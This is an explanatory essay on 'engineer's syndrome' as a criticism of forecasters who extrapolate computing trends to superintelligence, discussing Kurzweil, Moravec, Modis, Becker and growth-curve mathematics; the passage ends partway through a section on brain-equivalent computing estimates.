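# Engineer's syndrome and the extrapolation of computing trends to superintelligence

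## What engineer's syndrome means and how it came to be applied to AI forecasts

Engineer's syndrome, or engineer's disease, is an informal name for a technical expert's belief that skill in one field makes them an expert in others. It is not a medical or psychological diagnosis. According to *Engineer's Disease* (Wright, 2025), engineers do work that most people cannot do, often in subjects such as mathematics that are reputed to require intelligence, and they conclude that they must be good at other things too. People also joke about physicists and mathematicians having this belief, since so many other fields draw on their subjects.

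Critics have applied the label to people who predict superintelligent machines by extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the period in which it was measured. The best known of these forecasters is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and software engineer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. The Singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to follow. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel.

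Critics have also applied the label to the rationalists, a community that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Much of their work is about the danger advanced AI poses to humanity. Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Kurzweil, he expects superintelligence, but he relies less on smooth curves and more on the idea that machines will at some point start improving themselves.

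### The history of the term

The phrase is older than its present meaning. In *Origin of the term Engineer's Disease?*, Hactar (2016) asked users of Ask MetaFilter where it came from. One of them, languagehat, searched Google Books and found several uses from the 1990s, none with the present meaning. A writer in 1992 used it for explaining how a machine works without saying what it does. In 1993 it meant assuming that everybody knows what you know, in 1994 it described a man who always went by the book, and in a 1996 text it meant "creeping improvement sickness".

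Another user, otio, found the current sense in three places online. A blogger wrote in July 2002 that humbling experience had taught them that knowing a lot about one thing doesn't mean knowing a lot about everything. A commenter on the academic blog Crooked Timber defined the term similarly in November 2003, and a commenter on the technology site Slashdot called it a delusion in January 2004. Otio guessed that the meaning had arisen in several places at once. This evidence comes from a few amateur searches of text that could still be found in 2016, so the current sense existed by July 2002 and may well be older.

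The Crooked Timber commenter also suggested a cause: the sufferer is bright enough to see through the simplified explanations that teachers give beginners, but does not realise that there is more to the subject. James Nicoll (2008), in *James Nicoll On Engineer's Syndrome*, turned this idea into a satire in three stages. In the first, engineering schools teach "Lies for Engineers", models of other fields that are wrong but good enough for the purpose. The engineer notices the flaws, decides that the specialists are incompetent, and invents a replacement without checking whether their textbooks already deal with the problem. When the specialists object, the engineer takes this as further proof of their incompetence. In the second stage the engineer believes the specialists are conspiring, and by the third he assumes that every other profession is flawed and looks for the mistakes. Although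 Nicoll was joking, one can check in a particular case whether the person read what the specialists had written.

In October 2007 the technology columnist John Dvorak gave a different explanation in a column about Microsoft, which kept entering businesses it knew little about. *Engineers' Syndrome* (Kinsella, 2007) quotes him as saying that people who learn engineering come to see everything they do in life as a kind of engineering, and can then easily come to think they are geniuses at all of it, "because it's all the same, really." Dvorak added that engineers spot the syndrome in other engineers but never in themselves. Kinsella, a libertarian writer and former engineer, used the column to criticize engineers who work out a political philosophy from scratch because they think they are too clever to need the existing literature, and neither he nor Dvorak was writing about AI.

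*Engineers and woo*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, lists Kurzweil among engineers "out of their depth". It accuses him of treating all other fields, especially biology, as branches of computer science, citing as evidence his claims for alkaline water and for some 200 nutritional supplements a day. The list does not mention his predicted dates for machine intelligence. The article concedes that most engineers are perfectly reasonable and that quantitative evidence for the general tendency is lacking.

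### Becker's definition

The fullest recent account comes from Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are among its targets. In an interview, Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker gave a couple of definitions of engineer's disease. One is the habit of dismissing everything outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics as unimportant. But he said it really comes down to the idea that an expert who can solve one kind of very difficult problem is therefore an expert in every domain. He pointed out that Albert Einstein would not have been the world's greatest psychotherapist if he had gone into Freudian psychology. A longer version of the interview, Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*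 (2025), includes the premise behind this, which is that problems cannot all be ranked on a single scale from easy to hard, so solving hard problems in one field does not mean a person can solve supposedly easier ones in another.

The interviewer's introduction uses the term more loosely, for the belief that engineering can solve anything. That is a different belief, because someone could think every problem has an engineering solution and still defer to biologists about biology.

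Becker considers software engineers especially prone to the disease because they work with systems that people designed and built. Such systems have a logic that a person can follow, and the questions a person would think to ask about them generally have answers. After years of this work, programmers come to expect the same everywhere. But nobody designed the solar system or the ribosomes in a cell, and even human language evolved without a designer. Programmers who turn to biology or politics meet problems that may have no tidy answer.

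Engineer's syndrome explains some bad AI forecasts better than others. People design computer chips, so a software engineer's instincts about transistor counts and processor speeds should be sound. Becker's warning applies most strongly when a forecaster moves from chips to things nobody designed, such as the brain, disease or the economy. Current AI systems are hard to classify this way, because engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network but do not write the billions of numerical settings it produces, and they often cannot explain why the network behaves as it does. Becker also applies the term to a person whose errors, if Becker is right about them, have nothing to do with extrapolating a trend. In the interview, he singles out Curtis Yarvin as an excellent example of engineer's disease. Yarvin is a software engineer who argues for monarchy and who, Becker says, thinks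 he understands genetics better than geneticists.

In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Hendrix (2025) asked Becker about the "engineering mindset", the expectation that people can build their way out of social problems. Becker said he felt comfortable criticising it partly because he is a physicist and comes out of the same culture.

### Growth curves, AGI and superintelligence

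A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. The most famous example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, says Kurzweil's case depends on how closely such records fit an exponential curve, because he takes the fit as grounds for predicting what comes next. He extends the pattern from chips to technology in general and calls it the law of accelerating returns.

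Growth in the physical world eventually runs into limits. Becker gave Hendrix the example of energy use. If it kept rising by 3% a year, people would need all the energy on Earth within a couple of hundred years, and the sun's entire output about a thousand years after that. Many real processes follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off.

Suppose two chips each start with 1 million transistors, and both counts initially double every two years. The first count keeps doubling, but the second chip's technology has a ceiling of 1 billion.

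| Years from start | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 | 32 million | 31 million |
| 20 | 1.02 billion | 506 million |
| 30 | 32.8 billion | 970 million |

After ten years the two curves differ by 3%, which noise in real data can easily hide. After thirty years they differ by a factor of 34. An engineer with only the first decade's figures could fit either curve, and would need other information, such as what sets the ceiling, to choose between them.

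The endpoint of these forecasts is harder to define than the curves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, but writers differ on how capable it must be. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes a typical definition as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human. It objects that AGI's proponents, when asked about empathy or emotional intelligence, tend to exclude them, leaving a selection of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful.

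Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a similar definition from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It also quotes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who gives the much more demanding example of an AI, or a cluster of them, smarter than all 8 billion people together. A machine could meet the average-human standard for AGI years before it met Tegmark's, or conceivably never meet his. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI may therefore name different years because they define their terms differently.

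### From computing power to superintelligence

The forecasts that critics attack vary in detail, but most of them draw on some or all of the following chain of inference.

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially.
2. It reaches the level of the human brain, on a date that a forecaster can read off the curve after estimating how much computing the brain does.
3. More computing yields more ability, so a machine with as much computing as a brain can, with suitable software, do what a brain does.
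4. Measured ability keeps rising, on tests and in practical work, until machines match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks.
5. Machines at human level improve themselves, or design better successors, and the process ends in superintelligence.

The final step was the first to appear in print. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

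An argument like this is less certain than any of its steps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This calculation is a little unfair to the forecasters, because not all of them need every step. A forecaster with a good year-by-year record of what AI systems can do can extend that record directly, without comparing computers to the brain. Refuting that comparison would then damage Kurzweil's forecast but not this one.

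### The inference and the person

Critics of this reasoning tend to argue both that the inference is weak, for example because the trend will not continue or because computing power is the wrong thing to measure, and that the person making it lacks the knowledge to do so. Only the second criticism is an accusation of engineer's syndrome.

Critics often combine an objection to the reasoning with a remark about the people who accept it. A writer for HuffPost coined the term "Kurzweil Fallacy" for predicting a new civilisation from past trends in computer memory, processing speed and the amount of DNA that can be sequenced per dollar. The writer then wonders how such a sophisticated and successful inventor could miss the error. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) dismisses the case for the singularity as "bare extrapolation" and parodies it with an engineer who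 uses charts of steam-engine efficiency to predict a steam engine that travels in time. The essay also argues that people whose identity rests on being very smart would naturally imagine a god who is a supremely intelligent machine. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan cites evidence against Kurzweil's hopes of immortality, including a run of failed cancer drugs and the scant results of Alzheimer's research. He also calls the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil, a revival meeting for the faithful.

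*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a Korea Times column from October 2026, makes the argument after the trends have gone much further. OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, three years after the company described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. The columnist grants that projecting this progress forward makes it easy to see why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AI will cure all diseases. Although the headline criticizes the people, most of the column criticizes the extrapolation, using evidence that a reader can look up. For example, it cites a historian's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists were, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. If the comparison is fair, brilliant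 minds are a small part of what it takes to change the world, whether or not Altman understands intelligence.

The complaint about the person has a proper use, because most people cannot check a forecast of superintelligence themselves. They have to decide whom to trust, so it matters what the forecaster knows. Prospect's essay is largely about this. In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The essay objects that the press assumed the people who make the technology must know best where it leads. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise in the discussion.

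But the five steps call for knowledge from several professions. Chip engineers know about the growth of computing power, neuroscientists about the brain, and machine-learning researchers about what extra computing does for a model. Whether research speeds up when machines do it is partly a question for economists. Nobody has trained in all of these fields, so a critic can accuse almost any forecaster of straying outside their own. Critics are open to the same charge. By Becker's own rule, his doctorate in astrophysics gives him no special standing on AI, and his case has to rest on its arguments. He seems to accept this, since he told his interviewer that he wrote the book because earlier critics had dismissed Kurzweil and Yudkowsky without a detailed scientific breakdown of why they were wrong.

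The label does not fit everyone Becker wants to criticise. Engineer's disease requires a real skill that someone applies too widely. But in Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), Becker objects that the billionaires who promote space colonies have little or no expertise in engineering or astrophysics, and little to support their arguments except money.

Rationalists have also discussed the outsider's position. In *A little Learning is a dang'rous Thing*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant imagined an expert who receives 100 critical comments from non-experts, of which 99 are confused and one refutes the expert's argument. The comments as a whole are probably worth having, although each commenter would do well to be humble. The expert benefits only by judging the comments on their arguments, because the good one may come from someone no more qualified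 than the rest.

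## Extending the growth of computing power

### Henry Adams and the output of coal

People extrapolated the growth of technology long before computers existed. The American historian Henry Adams did so in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter he dated 1904. He used the world's coal output to measure the progress of society. By his rough estimate, the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He expected every American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, although ten more doublings would have multiplied the power of 1900 by only about a thousand.

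Adams dated the end of the process in an essay he finished on 1 January 1909, published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases instead of using coal, and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous phase's length. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17 and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, conflates the two calculations, so the date seems to come from the coal trend.

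The square-root rule is flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years. The phase after that lasts less than eight months, so thought reaches its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay.

People had at least measured coal output, and Adams knew the objection to extending its growth into the future. He wrote that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth. He also recalled that scientists fifty years earlier had assumed the acceleration could not last. He thought the discovery of radium had proved them wrong because it revealed a vast new store of energy. Kurzweil later defended his own forecast in much the same way, arguing that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits.

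### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the idea that technology builds on itself. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, then use those to design the next generation faster. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil regarded biological evolution as an earlier part of the same process and believed the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years.

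This is the source of his claim that the 21st century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years, which makes little difference to the argument.

His evidence from computing was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. For each he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies:

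- electromechanical calculators, such as those of the 1890 US census
- electrical relays, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum tubes
- separate transistors
- integrated circuits, in which many transistors share a chip.

Moore's law covers only the last of these. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth appears as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He called this "double exponential" growth, because the growth rate was growing exponentially.

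He also offered a small mathematical model to explain the curve. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V. It follows that

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate g, so that

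dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, so W = W₀exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential. (The formula he printed for this case is slightly wrong, because its logarithm grows with the square of time, but his assumptions do lead to the result he wanted.) The acceleration in the model therefore comes from rising expenditure, which matters when comparing the law with what happened after 2001.

Despite the name "Singularity", nothing in Kurzweil's model becomes infinite on a particular date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he preferred double exponential growth partly because its curve never becomes vertical. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

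### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that each single technology follows an S-curve. They disagree about whether growth as a whole has a ceiling that matters in this century. Ten years of data could not separate the two chips that each started with a million transistors, and the formulas show why. For exponential growth, the amount x grows at a constant rate r:

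dx/dt = rx, so x(t) = x₀e^(rt).

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), so x(t) = K / [1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)].

The growth rate on the logistic curve is r(1 − x/K), which falls very slowly at first. An example is a technology that initially doubles every two years.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 years |
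| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years |
| 90% | 10% | 20 years |

A forecaster who knows the growth rate only to within 10% can't tell whether growth has a ceiling at ten times the present level or has no ceiling. This technology goes from 10% of its ceiling to 90% in less than 13 years, so little growth may be left by the time the slowdown is obvious.

A bad formula can fit data for a long time. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. The population had grown faster than an exponential because its growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size. This gives the equation dN/dt = aN², which has the solution N = 1/[a(T − t)]. Under this formula, the population doubles whenever the time left until T halves, and it becomes infinite at T, which the paper calculated as Friday, 13 November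 2026.

That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Becker uses the example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, and notes that the three researchers were joking about the outcome. The annual growth rate peaked at 2.2% in 1963, three years after they published, and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023. But according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. Anyone who looked only at the total could have thought the formula still worked, three decades after the growth rate began to fall.

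The example does not refute Kurzweil directly, because he did not predict that any quantity would become infinite. But the formula was not safe to extend by even 70 years, despite two thousand years of population data, and Kurzweil's record of computing covered only one century.

### The chart of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added a much longer record. He plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, using logarithmic axes for how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. The intervals between events shrank toward the present, and the points fell close to a straight line.

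Becker thinks the line reflects how people remember history. Most of us can name many people from the last century, a few from the 18th and hardly any from the 12th, and we remember events in the same way. Suppose someone picks one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and others from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps form a perfectly straight line, whatever the events are. Someone who made the same kind of list in 1500 would also get a line heading for their own time.

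Becker also objects to the choice of events. Kurzweil's biological milestones mostly lead towards human beings, as if we were the goal of evolution. His technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, the railway and the telegraph, and almost everything that happened outside Eurasia. Kurzweil's partial answer is that he found the same pattern in lists from fifteen different sources, which makes it less likely that he picked events to suit his theory. But this does not solve the problem of memory, because the people who wrote those lists were looking back from roughly the same point in history.

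Some of Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis had combined lists from thirteen sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) explains how he turned these dates into a curve. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so shorter gaps necessarily mean larger increases in complexity.

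Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. Apart from the most recent point, which lay below the exponential, the two fitted about equally well. But they gave completely different dates for future milestones.

| Future milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
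| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

If the exponential had been right, the world would have seen five events comparable to nuclear energy or the Internet by 2021. Modis counted none, and concluded that change was at its peak and would soon slow down.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years before Modis's logistic curve had predicted one. He refitted the curve using only human milestones and some new lists (ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries, which he checked and edited), and now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. An exponential curve had predicted too many milestones, and his original logistic curve predicted the next one too late. It's hard to say what would count as evidence against either curve, since Modis decides which events are milestones.

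Modis had raised the problem of memory himself in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what the Internet was, and suggested that forgetting alone might explain the whole pattern. He partly withdrew the suggestion in his 2025 paper, arguing that people are unlikely to forget the greatest events and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. This is a reasonable defence, but six dates are few to base a forecast on.

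Fisher and Severini think that Modis trusts S-curves too much, just as Kurzweil trusts exponentials too much. In 2005, Modis fitted a logistic curve to the spread of the Internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had warned that new data could change the curve, but Internet use ought to have suited his method, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. Technology as a whole has no such known limit. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

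The chart of milestones is weak evidence for either side. The chart of computers is better, because the price and speed of an old machine do not depend on how well anyone remembers it.

### Whether new technologies arrive on time

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He replies to critics who point to this limit that another technology will take over, as has already happened at least four times in the history of computing. In his view, each technology's growth follows an S-curve, and when one curve flattens the next begins, so that together they form a continuing exponential.

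Computing power can keep growing exponentially even if each technology levels off, provided that good enough successors arrive often enough. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the one before, and that a new one takes over every 20 years. Computing power then doubles about every two years over the long run. If one successor takes 40 years to arrive, the doubling time over that period is about four years. If none arrives, growth stops. Kurzweil's law therefore requires inventors to keep producing large enough improvements at short enough intervals, and the only reason to expect this is that they have done it before.

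He thought improvements would continue because an evolutionary process creates its own resources. Rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, but each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but did not expect anyone to approach it in this century.

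Becker replies with the history of human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 mph. Trains matched that speed by 1830, and then cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over from the last, in line with Kurzweil's law. The increases ended on 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 mph, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans*. The Artemis II astronauts came within 1% of that speed in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026). If the average growth between 1830 and 1969 had continued, someone would by now have travelled at more than 360,000 mph.

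Speed and computing differ importantly in demand. Few customers would pay to go faster than Apollo 10, while people have bought each new generation of chips in enormous numbers, which funded the next. Still, the speed record is an example of technologies replacing one another for over a century until nothing replaced the last of them.

Becker consulted Tsu-Jae King Liu, the dean of engineering at Berkeley, a member of Intel's board and co-inventor of the type of transistor that advanced chips came to use. She told him that whether Moore's law still holds depends on which version one means. The cost of each transistor used to fall steadily but has risen in the most recent generations, so in that sense the law has stopped. The number of transistors in the most advanced packages is still doubling roughly every two years, and she expects this to last until the end of the decade. Manufacturers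 achieve this by stacking layers of transistors, and whole chips, on top of one another.

Becker concludes that the exponential shrinking of transistors is over. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, and he says that the smallest transistors yet made measure around 0.3 nanometres. That figure describes one part of an experimental device, and the transistors in commercial chips sit tens of nanometres apart, so he overstates how close the industry is to the limit. But the size of atoms does set a limit, and he is right that stacking transistors can't replace shrinking them for long. If transistors stay the same size, each doubling of their number doubles the volume of the chip.

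Kurzweil expected the next technology to be three-dimensional computing, and he was broadly right. His 2001 essay listed three-dimensional silicon among the candidates, but he was most enthusiastic about circuits made from carbon nanotubes. By 2005 he was predicting that nanotubes would take over when silicon reached its limits, which they haven't done. Quantum computers are no substitute either, because they promise large gains only on certain specialised problems.

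### The rising cost of steady growth

Besides reaching physical limits, a trend might end because it becomes too expensive to continue. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of chip density with the number of researchers working on it, and found that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth rate had stayed about the same, so each researcher was contributing about one eighteenth as much to it. That is a fall in research productivity of about 6.5% a year over the period Becker gives, 1971 to 2014.

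Becker takes this to mean that Moore's law shows diminishing returns, the opposite of what Kurzweil claimed. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that the conclusion depends on how output is measured. The number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold over the same period. Even after dividing by 18 to account for the growth in the number of researchers, each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971.

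Both calculations are correct, but a forecast that computing power will keep doubling every two years depends on the percentage growth, which has become harder to sustain. The study found a similar decline across the economy as a whole, with the United States having to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. A country can do this for a long time, but not for ever, by training more scientists and hiring more of its population into research.

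The finding is easier to reconcile with Kurzweil's model than with his slogan. He assumed from the start that people would devote more and more resources to computing, but he did not expect that they would need the extra resources just to maintain the growth rate.

### What happened to computing power after 2001

Kurzweil's model can be checked against the record, because he fitted a formula to his chart:

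log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

According to this formula, the computing power that a dollar buys should have risen about 25-million-fold between 2001 and 2026. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has grown by about 1.5 times a year for the past six decades. At that rate, the increase since 2001 is about 25,000-fold, a thousandth of what the formula gives. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, because his projections after 2000 assumed a simpler kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper. But he also expected the doubling time, which he put at one year in 2001, to keep shrinking, and growth of 1.5 times a year means doubling every 1.7 years.

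Computing power per dollar has so far grown roughly exponentially, not double exponentially. It kept growing even as the cost of each transistor stopped falling, because designers found other ways to get more out of a chip, such as graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Kurzweil can fairly cite this as support for his view that growth in computing power would outlast any single way of achieving it.

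The computing power behind AI has grown much faster. AI researchers use "compute" to mean the number of calculations available to run or train an AI system, and a training run is the process that produces a model from data. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs has increased about fourfold every year over the last decade. Most of this came from spending. Investment in computing hardware grew by about 2.5 times a year, and 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, which is close to the fourfold growth they report. Over ten years, better hardware at these rates multiplies compute by about 58 and higher spending multiplies it by about 9,500. (Better algorithms also let developers get the same result from fewer calculations, but that is a separate trend.)

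Companies got bigger training runs mainly by buying more machines. Spending on AI hardware rose by 2.5 times a year, while computing power per dollar kept growing at about its old rate. This supports only part of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He wrote that people would spend more on computing as it became more cost-effective, and they have. But in his model, the extra money also speeds up the growth of knowledge, and computers then improve faster.

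This makes the fourfold growth largely an investment trend, limited mainly by money, electricity and manufacturing. If a company spends $1 billion on hardware for a training run in 2026 and the cost multiplies by 2.5 each year, the equivalent run will need $98 billion of hardware in 2031 and $9.5 trillion in 2036, nearly a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. A company might pay $98 billion if it expected AI to earn the money back. Raising $9.5 trillion for a single run is much harder to imagine, unless AI had already made the economy far larger.

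Electricity becomes a problem sooner. Companies are already investing in AI sites that draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a dollar's worth of hardware keeps using the same amount of power, a site that grows with spending will need 98 gigawatts after five years, or about a fifth of average electricity demand in the United States. More efficient chips would help only if they used less power per dollar of their price. A developer could spread a training run across several sites, but would still need the electricity.

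Chip production has to grow too. If chip prices stay the same, increasing spending 2.5-fold each year means buying 2.5 times as many chips. AI companies can get them for a while by outbidding other customers, but after that someone has to build new factories, which takes years. Stacking more transistors into each package helps, but Liu expects the number per package to grow exponentially only until the end of the decade.

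Genewein and colleagues think the pace of the last decade might continue until at least 2030, but they accept that AI could reach the limits of its current approach by then. They do not claim to know when growth will slow. The formula for the S-curve shows why nobody can determine this from the data, so an estimate has to be based on budgets, power stations and chip factories.

If spending stopped growing but hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, the largest training runs would still get bigger. A thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of five, so one forecast for 2031 would arrive in 2043. Even that assumes hardware would improve as fast as before. Chip sales fund much of the research behind each new generation, and Bloom and colleagues found that this research needs more and more people to produce the same rate of growth.

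## Comparing computers with the brain

To predict the date of human-level AI from the growth of computing power, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power is enough. Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, both used the human brain as the standard. They estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then projected when an affordable machine would reach that number.

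If a computer now does C calculations per second, the target is B, and computing power doubles every D years, the wait in years is

D × log₂(B/C).

A computer 1,000 times slower than the brain needs about ten doublings in speed to match it, because 2^10 = 1,024. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes 15 years. Moore's law and other hardware trends give the doubling time, and a computer's current speed is easy to look up, but the brain's equivalent speed is hard to estimate.

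### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do a similar job.

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it updates them about ten times a second.
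2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second.

The last step depends on how size is measured. Moravec compared volumes. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million), so scaling up by neurons gives 10^12, a hundredth of his estimate. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina.

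Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took this agreement as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so if his figure for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have assumed one three-hundredth with equally little evidence.

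Moravec had in mind efficient programs that would do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, rather than a simulation of each cell. His figure works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate one.

The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion instructions per second, and he expected their successors to be powerful enough within a decade. But he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do, so he expected such machines only once the price fell to about $1,000, which he predicted would happen before 2030. He was wrong about the spending, since companies now pay billions for AI hardware. The same paper contains a good reason to spend that much: a company can train a program once on a huge computer and then copy it onto any number of cheaper machines.

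### Kurzweil's figures and the date of 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that "functional equivalence" with the brain would take 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. He meant a program that does what each region of the brain does, without copying how its neurons do it. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses the top of this range. He estimated that simulating the behaviour of every neuron and every synapse (the connection between two neurons) would take 10^19 calculations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second through each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal.

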